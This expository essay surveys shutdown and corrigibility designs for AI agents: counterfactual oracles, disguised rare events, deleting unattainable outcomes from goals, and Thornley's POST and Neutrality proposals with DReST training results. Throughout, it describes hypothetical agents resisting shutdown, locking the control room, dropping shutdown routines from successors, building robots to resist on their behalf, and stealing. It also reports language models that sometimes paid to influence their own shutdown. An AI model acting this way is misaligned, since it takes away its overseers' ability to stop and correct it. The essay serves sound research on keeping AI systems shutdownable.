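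The counterfactual oracle earns its reward differently. After it writes its answer *o*, a random device erases the answer with probability 0.01.

- If the device does not erase the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
- If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automatic judge keeps a copy, waits for the month's sales F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

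Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a "proper scoring rule", a formula whose average is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. One such rule is S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

| Forecast | Average score in erased runs | Average reward over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −400 | −4 |
| 175 | −6,025 | −60.25 |

The oracle therefore outputs 100, the average of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle would earn no extra reward, because in 99% of runs the reward is already fixed at zero when people read the answer, and in the other 1% they never read it. As with the unreliable link to the stop button, this works only if the oracle cannot influence the random device.

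The device will erase about ten of every thousand answers. An oracle that learns from experience can learn from these erasures, because they show what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. A public forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast.

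The network learned only from erased runs, and its error fell to zero in those runs but not in the others. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. Under this formula, even a perfectly trained network has a mean squared error of about 19 if people ask about every company equally often. Similarly, the owner sells about 130 umbrellas after reading a forecast of 100.

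People sometimes want that error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a useful prediction of a future risk should prove false, because people act on it. A warning that the umbrella warehouse will flood is useful if it leads the owner to fix the drains. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. The owner would then never lose an answer, but the oracle would no longer get feedback from erased runs and would have to learn in some other way what happens when nobody reads its answers.

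The original design works only for questions whose answers the judge can check after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the device erases the answer.

Under that condition, the oracle could do a small part of the work of indirect normativity. The designer could ask, "Which product will the owner choose after a week's thought, and how probable is that choice?" If the device erases the answer, the owner thinks for a week and records her decision. Otherwise, the factory gets the prediction at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe suitable scoring rules. Under one of them, an oracle that names a product and honestly reports the probability *p* that she will choose it earns *p*² on average in erased runs. If *p* is 0.7 for umbrellas and 0.3 for coats, umbrellas earn 0.49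 and coats 0.09, so the oracle names umbrellas. The owner has to spend a week thinking for about one in every hundred questions, and nobody could do the same for questions that require centuries of thought.

### How people react to a very rare failure

The designer might hope to save the owner's time by making erasures much rarer. If the device erased one answer in a billion, the table's rewards would shrink but their order would stay the same. Feedback would almost disappear. Armstrong also worries about how people would behave when an erasure did happen.

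He imagines a goal that refers to the tiny chance that an AI fails to switch on. The designer wants to know what the world would be like without the AI. But people who saw a one-in-a-billion failure might decide that all their models were wrong and start to behave wildly, or they might be embarrassed and switch the AI on again.

Either reaction would spoil the umbrella forecast. Suppose people who discovered such a rare erasure would close the factory for inspection 80% of the time, selling nothing that month, and would otherwise sell 100. Average sales given an erasure are then 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the oracle predicts 20. But people read the forecast only in ordinary months, when the figure reflects a panic that will almost certainly never occur.

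If people ask again after an erasure, the forecast errs in the other direction. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate it. If people read a forecast of 100 from the second oracle, sales will average 130, so the first oracle should forecast about 130. If people always keep asking until they get an answer they can read, some forecast always influences sales. When every oracle gives the same answer, the only consistent forecast is 175, the self-fulfilling number that the erasures were supposed to prevent.

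Armstrong's remedy is to make the rare failure look like a common one. The signal that switches on the AI first passes through a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, then through a stage that blocks it with a tiny probability ε. If either stage blocks the signal, people see only that it didn't arrive. The AI's goal still refers to the rare block. The AI can know about the arrangement, because the remedy only requires that people can't tell the two blocks apart.

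If ε is one in a billion, the rare stage accounts for about

0.99 × 10^−9 / 0.01 ≈ 10^−7

of all blocked signals. People who find a blocked signal will therefore assume that the common stage was responsible and see no reason to doubt their understanding of physics. A 1% chance is also large enough for them to plan for. Armstrong suggests that they could make commitments or buy insurance in advance, so that they don't ignore the failure and immediately try again.

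This deals well with panic but less well with retrying, because restarting a machine that fails once in a hundred times is ordinary behaviour. The commitments have to prevent retrying, perhaps with a switch that locks for a month after a block. They also change the hypothetical case, so that the designer learns what people would do without the AI if they had insurance and a contingency plan, which may not be what they would do if they had never expected to have the AI.

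The disguise must also last until all the events that the goal counts have happened. Suppose an engineer always opens the machine after six weeks and finds out which stage blocked the signal. A forecast of next month's sales is safe, but a forecast of next year's sales again depends on how people react to a one-in-a-billion event. The disguise also doesn't fool the AI, so it doesn't remove the AI's own suspicion that somebody has tampered with the machine.

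The remedy uses up one run in a hundred, which the rare event was meant to avoid. For the oracle, the designer could drop the rare stage and use the common one, because people would be just as prepared for it and it would happen often enough to supply feedback. The rare stage is worth keeping only if a goal would cause trouble when the event it refers to really occurred. Armstrong adds that the disguise is unsuitable if the rare event is very dangerous. For example, nobody should arrange for a dangerous AI to appear to escape, with effects similar to those of a real escape, once in every hundred runs.

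### The conditional fallacy

Even somebody who could see the hypothetical case perfectly might learn the wrong thing from it. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, gave a name to a mistake that he found in several theories of knowledge and ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". Imagine defining a still pond as one on which you would see no ripples if you waded in to look. Wading in makes ripples, so by this definition no pond is ever still. The general argument goes as follows:

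1. A theory defines a property with a conditional: a thing has the property exactly when it would pass some test if certain circumstances held.
2. Those circumstances don't hold at present.
3. Bringing them about would change the thing in a way that affects the test.
4. The result of the test therefore depends on what the thing would be like after the change.
5. So the thing may have the property and fail the test, or lack the property and pass it.

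The third premise needs separate support in each case. Wading into a pond disturbs it, but laying a ruler on a table doesn't change the table's length, so this objection doesn't apply to defining length by what a ruler would show.

On one theory, something is good for a person exactly when she would want it if she were fully informed and rational. The owner of an umbrella factory doesn't know how many umbrellas people will buy, and a market survey would help her. If she were fully informed, she would already know the answer and wouldn't want the survey. The theory therefore implies that the survey is not good for her, even though she needs it because she isn't fully informed.

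Philosophers who want to keep the idea usually treat the informed owner as an adviser and ask what she would want her actual, uninformed self to do. She doesn't need a survey herself, but she would tell her actual self to order one. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly defines utility as how good he would judge a world to be after an idealised process of reflection. He would be judging that world, not choosing things for his idealised self.

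The adviser's changed circumstances can still affect her advice. A person who knew everything might find her former hopes trivial, as adults often do with the hopes of children, and recommend a life that her actual self would hate. It may also be impossible to describe her consistently. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) discusses the ideal of a viewpoint from which someone would know what each of her possible lives would be like from the inside, including a religious life and various secular ones. She may have to believe to know the religious life this way, and doubt to know a secular one. If she remembers both and lives neither, her view of each may differ from that of somebody living it. The debate also extends to what gives people reasons to act. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) rejects Kate Manne's defence of one form of the view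 that a person's reasons depend on her own motives.

### Applying the argument to the three designs

Christiano's scheme satisfies the third premise. Centuries in a simulated environment would change anyone, and the utility function they wrote at the end might reflect boredom, loneliness or an obsession they developed during that time.

A defender can say that the scheme commits no fallacy, because it isn't meant to define what the owner values now. A designer may give an agent any goal, and this one is to maximise U. That answers the objection that the definition is mistaken, but the original specification was to make what the owner would want. If the simulated centuries change her values in ways that she would now reject, U is the wrong goal, even though it is precise.

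Another reply is that the purpose of reflection is to change one's views. If the owner drops a prejudice after examining it, the difference between her present and later opinions is an improvement. But it is hard to tell improvement from corruption without already knowing which values are right. *On the limits of idealized values*, an online essay, argues that a person's hypothetical selves can't settle what she should value unless she lets them. She may treat one as a trusted adviser and ignore another. An agent that maximises U can't make that choice for her, because the designer chose a single hypothetical self in advance and made its judgment final.

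QACI changes the owner less. She keeps her house, her friends and her memories, and each round lasts only a week. But she can still be misled over a long series of rounds, because persuasive but false notes may pass from one round to the next.

The swap can also change the facts she is supposed to judge. Suppose one of the agent's possible actions is to make sure that nobody disturbs her this week. In the altered world, the question has already disturbed her, so she may score that action zero. In the real world, where she never received the question, she may want a quiet week. She can avoid the error by answering as if she were advising the owner who never saw *q′*. The request to "return a good scoring of actions" doesn't include this instruction, so she has to think of it herself or the designers have to add it.

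Advice can't restore every fact that the swap removes. Suppose the goal is to make whatever the owner would come to want by Friday if nobody prompted her. The owner who receives *q′* can only predict what she would have wanted, though she may predict it well.

The counterfactual oracle avoids the fallacy as long as people understand that its answer is the average sales given that nobody reads the forecast, not a prediction of sales after people read it. The owner would be the one making the mistake if she took 100 as the number of umbrellas she would really sell and ran out.

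Because erasures do happen, she can also measure how much the hypothetical case differs from the actual one. Suppose the factory sometimes lets her spend a week choosing a product even after she has read the oracle's prediction. If she chooses umbrellas in 70% of erased runs and in 90% of the runs where she has read "umbrellas", reading the prediction has raised her chance of choosing umbrellas by 20 percentage points. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, she would need several thousand questions to measure that difference with any precision.

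## Leaving unreachable outcomes out of the goal

The counterfactual oracle's goal refers to an erasure that happens about once in a hundred questions. But once workmen have removed the factory's stop button, the designer's instructions for what to do after a press refer to an event that no policy can bring about. The simplest repair is to delete those instructions. The utility function is then defined only on weakly attainable histories, meaning those to which at least one policy gives positive probability.

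### The one-line argument

Let h₀ be a history that no policy can bring about. If the designer changes its utility by any finite amount d, the expected utility of each policy π changes by

P(h₀ | π) × d = 0 × d = 0,

so every policy keeps its value and the agent makes the same choices. The same holds for a whole event that has probability zero under every policy. Since the number makes no difference, the designer can leave it out and have the program skip histories with probability zero.

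An outcome can be left out of the goal only if its probability is zero under every policy, not only under the agent's plan. A designer who deleted the utilities of pressed histories because the agent planned to lock the door would leave the prompt start without a value.

The argument also assumes that the agent's beliefs and set of actions stay fixed, and that no other history's utility depends on the deleted one. Armstrong's correction violates the last assumption because it uses days without a press to value days with one. A simpler goal can violate it too. Suppose the owner wants the agent to make more goods than the old machine would have made, and workmen scrap the old machine overnight. If that machine would have made 80 goods, a day's output of 100 is worth 20, but the agent needs the figure of 80 to calculate this. The designer can save the figure before deleting the old machine's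 histories. That isn't enough if the old machine's output would have varied with the day's materials, because the agent then has to calculate a new figure each day.

A different problem arises if the agent gains new actions after the goal is set. Suppose the designer deletes the goal's instructions for a button press, and at ten o'clock a van delivers parts for a new button. The agent can now fit the button, a policy that nobody considered at dawn. If it does and the manager presses the button, the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer a safe shutdown to carrying on.

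### When the agent finds that the outcome is possible

An agent that learns only by conditioning on what it observes never needs the deleted utility, because conditioning rescales probabilities, and an event that starts with probability zero keeps it. But Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent would keep betting against the event at any odds, however strong the evidence for it. A more competent agent would replace its model of the world, and might then find that a button press is possible after all.

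Replacing an agent's model can leave its goal without a meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places, but its utility function covers only four.

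De Blanc translates the new places into the old ones. His program searches for two tables of probabilities, one for translating in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one. The second and fourth places matched the old second and third, and the middle place matched each of those about equally. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other place got 0. If the designer had valued the four old places at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the new middle place would have been worth about 1/2.

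De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also has to start from the old utilities. Suppose the designer deletes the utility of 60 for a safe shutdown when the workmen remove the button, and the agent later finds a second button in the basement. The nearest situations in its old model are days without a button, when only output counts, so under the translated goal the agent carries on after a press. If the designer had kept the 60, a press in the basement could have matched a press of the original button. By the one-line argument, keeping it would have done no harm as long as the agent's beliefs stayed the same.

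A utility function over actions and observations avoids part of this problem, because a record such as "the alarm sounded at noon and the agent shut down" means the same under any model. This helps only if the designer hasn't left that record out of the utility function. De Blanc mentions this option but finds it unsatisfactory, because designers care about what happens in the world and the agent's inputs are only a proxy for that. He ends by suggesting that designers might assign utilities to only some states of a single model and have the agent generalise to the rest, but he doesn't say how the agent would do this.

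### Successors without the clause

Even if the designer keeps the clause about the button, the agent may leave it out when building another agent. Soares and colleagues wanted to rule this out. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) notes that their definition of corrigibility requires an agent to keep accepting correction as it creates new agents and modifies itself.

Suppose the factory agent is writing a program to replace itself. With a shutdown routine, the program makes 100 goods a day. Without one, it runs faster and makes 101, but it keeps running after the button is pressed, which the original goal values at 0. If the agent assigns probability zero to a button press, it leaves the routine out. If the manager then installs a new button, the program ignores it.

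Giving a press some positive probability may not be enough. If the chance of a press is ε, the successor with the routine is worth 100(1 − ε) + 60ε, and the one without it is worth 101(1 − ε). The agent includes the routine only if ε is greater than 1/61, or about 1.6%.

In a 2019 paper, Holtman tried to deal with this problem by adding a safety layer to the agent. He developed his proofs alongside toy simulations of a car factory, and argued that the agent has a reason to protect the key parts of the layer unless hostile forces in its world are strong enough to break the layer. But Thornley says that Holtman's agents, like Armstrong's, act as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, and so have no reason to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. The two claims may be compatible, since an agent could protect the part of its program that balances its utilities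 while neglecting the equipment that carries out a shutdown.

### Preferences that nobody could act on

Deleting a history's utility also removes every comparison between that history and others. If nobody could ever choose between two options, it is not obvious that a preference between them means anything. Broome calls such preferences non-practical.

His example is a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. His preferences seem to go in a circle. He can answer that there are two ways of staying at home, and rank his options like this:

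1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Climbing in the Alps
4. Staying at home after turning down the Alps

This ranking is not circular, but transitivity now requires him to prefer the first option to the fourth. He could never face a choice between those two, because the trip he is offered determines which way of staying at home is available.

Broome argues that without such preferences, transitivity would rule nothing out, because anyone with circular preferences could remove the circle by counting one option as two. This is awkward for the view that a preference is only a disposition to choose, since no choice could reveal whether the traveller ranks the first option above the fourth.

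A possible reply draws on Jeffrey's decision theory, which ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news. The traveller can prefer one piece of news to another even if he can't choose which is true. He might be relieved to learn that the trip he turned down last year was to Rome and not to the Alps. This gives the preference some content, at least for somebody who can make such judgements.

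The one-line argument is inconclusive because it covers only what an agent does. A traveller who sees no difference between the two ways of staying at home might make the same three choices as Broome's traveller, but he would have no consistent ranking to justify them. If the designer deletes such comparisons from an agent's goal, nobody can use them to check whether the rest of the goal makes sense.

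### An agent that compares only equal lengths

Thornley's proposal keeps all the outcomes but leaves out some comparisons between them. It starts from the difficulty, also seen in Holtman's simulations, of keeping an agent exactly indifferent between a short run that ends in a shutdown and a longer one. If the agent's preferences cover every pair of options, any small improvement to one run makes the agent prefer that run.

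Thornley therefore wants agents with no preference at all between runs of different lengths. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should satisfy "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST:

- It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

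Here "prefers" means the agent would always choose one option over the other, and "has no preference" means it would choose at random. Thornley compares this to somebody who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint flavours, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

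An agent deployed in the world chooses between actions with uncertain results. Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, an agent that satisfies POST prefers one action to another only if both give positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths. He then adds the principle that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. An agent that follows this principle never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

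His main example is an agent that wants paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown.

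The argument requires that resisting shutdown make the agent do worse at its goal for at least one trajectory length and better for none. Thornley expects this to be true in almost all situations, because resisting takes resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

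Successors are another concern. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to create another agent is to copy itself, and a perfect copy would also be neutral. This helps with full replacements, but the factory agent may also write small programs to control single machines. Those programs wouldn't be copies, and the agent might have no reason to give them a stop routine.

### Neutrality+

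Neutrality alone often gives no verdict. Suppose one action earns a dollar in the first step and nothing in the second, while another earns nothing in the first and three dollars in the second. The first action is better if the agent runs for only one step, and the second is better if it runs for two. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles such cases by adding up the average utility at each length without multiplying by the length's probability:

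score of action a = sum over lengths l of w_l × E[u | length l; a].

Thornley includes the weights w_l in the scale of the utility function for each length. With equal weights, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent makes the investment.

The designer sets the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between certain gambles. For a dollar to count equally at both lengths, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

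- an even chance of a one-step run that earns a dollar or a two-step run that earns nothing
- an even chance of a one-step run that earns nothing or a two-step run that earns a dollar

Different weights can make the agent act as if it believed in any fixed distribution over lengths, even if its actual beliefs are accurate. It doesn't care about the probabilities of the different lengths, so it behaves like an agent that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

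This can make the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn one dollar honestly or steal two. The probability of shutdown after the first step is 0.99 if it steals and 0.01 if it works honestly. If the agent survives the first step, it earns another 100 dollars. Honest work earns 100 dollars on average and stealing earns 3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns one dollar more for any given shutdown time. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to care about obeying the law. This works only if somebody notices the theft and the damage is small enough to repair.

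Neutrality+ also has the same form as the fixed-weight formula, so the lottery device defeats it too. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 over a full day and 5 if the agent shuts down at noon. With equal weights, it scores 15. The agent could instead buy the one-in-a-million ticket, worth 1,000 if it wins, and build a device that shuts the agent down at noon unless the ticket wins. The agent then runs for a full day only if it has won, so this plan scores 0 for shutting down at noon plus 1,000 for a full day, and the agent prefers it to ordinary work.

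Thornley accepts that his agents have such motives, which he calls "managing the news", but expects them to matter little in practice. In his example, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. The robot raises the agent's average at the longer length from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves its average at the shorter length at 2. If the robot costs a dollar at both lengths, the sum of the two averages is 3.33 with the robot and 4.5 without it, so the agent doesn't build it. On these numbers, it would build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

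He also argues that agents would usually make such commitments openly, because hiding them takes resources, and that the most attractive commitments would be to shut down after all but the very best news. He considers this fairly benign. It is safer than resisting shutdown, but a factory agent that had built the lottery device would be shut down at noon almost every day.

### When an action makes a length impossible

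All of this applies only if the available actions have the same possible lengths. Suppose the factory agent's model assigns zero probability to a press once the control room is locked. Starting promptly can lead to a shutdown at noon or a full day, but locking the door can lead only to a full day. The agent then has no preference between the two actions and chooses at random, so on some days it locks the door. Increasing the output lost by locking the door doesn't help, because the agent has no preference between actions with different sets of possible lengths, however much their output differs.

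If the model instead includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a press after the door is locked, and the delay from locking reduces output by two goods no matter when the day ends, the agent never locks the door. It compares 100 goods without locking to 98 with locking for a full day, and 50 to 48 for a day that ends at noon.

Thornley argues that a competent agent will always give every length of its run some probability under every action, which makes each length strongly attainable. Suppose instead that an agent takes an action that it thinks rules out some length. If it learns by conditioning, no evidence could ever persuade it that its run will have that length, and it would accept ruinous bets against that length.

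This is a good reason to design agents that way, but a particular agent's model may still treat a tiny probability as zero. A designer who writes the model by hand, as in the factory example, can make the same mistake.

Even when the probabilities are positive, the averages can also mislead the agent. Neutrality+ gives a length its full weight even if it is very unlikely after a given action, so the averages can depend heavily on what the agent would infer from an unlikely length. In a variation on the paperclip example, the agent treats surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power, and expects ten paperclips in that case instead of two. With equal weights, resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so the agent resists.

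Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a feeble attempt leads the agent to expect 11 paperclips if it survives, but raises its chance of surviving by only 0.0001. The agent prefers this attempt even though it will almost certainly fail. Thornley also expects such effects to fade as the agent becomes surer of its abilities, while the drawback of resisting remains.

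### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley and others have also developed a method, called DReST, for training agents to satisfy POST. It puts the agent through a series of runs and reduces its reward for choosing a length it has already chosen. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate between lengths.

Suppose there are two runs, a perfect run earns 1 at either length, and repeating a length reduces the second reward by 10%. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9, while one that chooses each length with probability 1/2 earns 1.95 on average, which is the highest average any probabilities can give.

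In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with simple agents in grid worlds. The agents collect coins, and in some places they can press a button that postpones the end of the run. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models, using tasks the agents had not seen in training.

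They use two measures. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −(sum over lengths l of P(l) × log₂ P(l)).

With two possible lengths, an agent scores 0 if it always picks the same one and 1 if it picks both equally often. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports the scores in the first four rows below, and another version of the paper reports those in the last row. PPO and A2C are standard methods for training neural networks by trial and error.

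| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four other language models | 0.990 to 0.998 | 0.65 to 0.88 |

A Neutrality of 0.65 means the agent's choices are fairly uneven. With two lengths, an agent would get that score by choosing one of them five times out of six.

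The neural networks trained with DReST scored 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher on Usefulness than networks with a more conventional reward. A higher score doesn't imply that they collected more coins, and Thorstad objects that the measure ignores the benefit of a longer run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 99 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button collects 99 coins and a neutral agent collects 50 on average, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. Thorstad says that extending the long run can make this loss arbitrarily large. The number of coins lost can grow without limit, but with two equally likely lengths the neutral agent still collects, on average, at least half the coins it could have collected.

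Cullen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would pay to influence when a shutdown happened, in a setting unlike their training. This comes closer to the behaviour that Thornley's argument is about. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
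| Qwen before DReST | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Llama before DReST | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The training clearly changed the models' behaviour, but they still sometimes gave something up to influence a shutdown, which a neutral agent would never do. This may be because DReST rewards choosing randomly between lengths, and the models carried some of that randomness over to choices where they should always have refused.

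How much this matters depends on how an operator runs the model. If Qwen always takes its most likely action, it would pay on about 1% of prompts. If it samples its actions and has a 0.3 chance of paying each time, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities.
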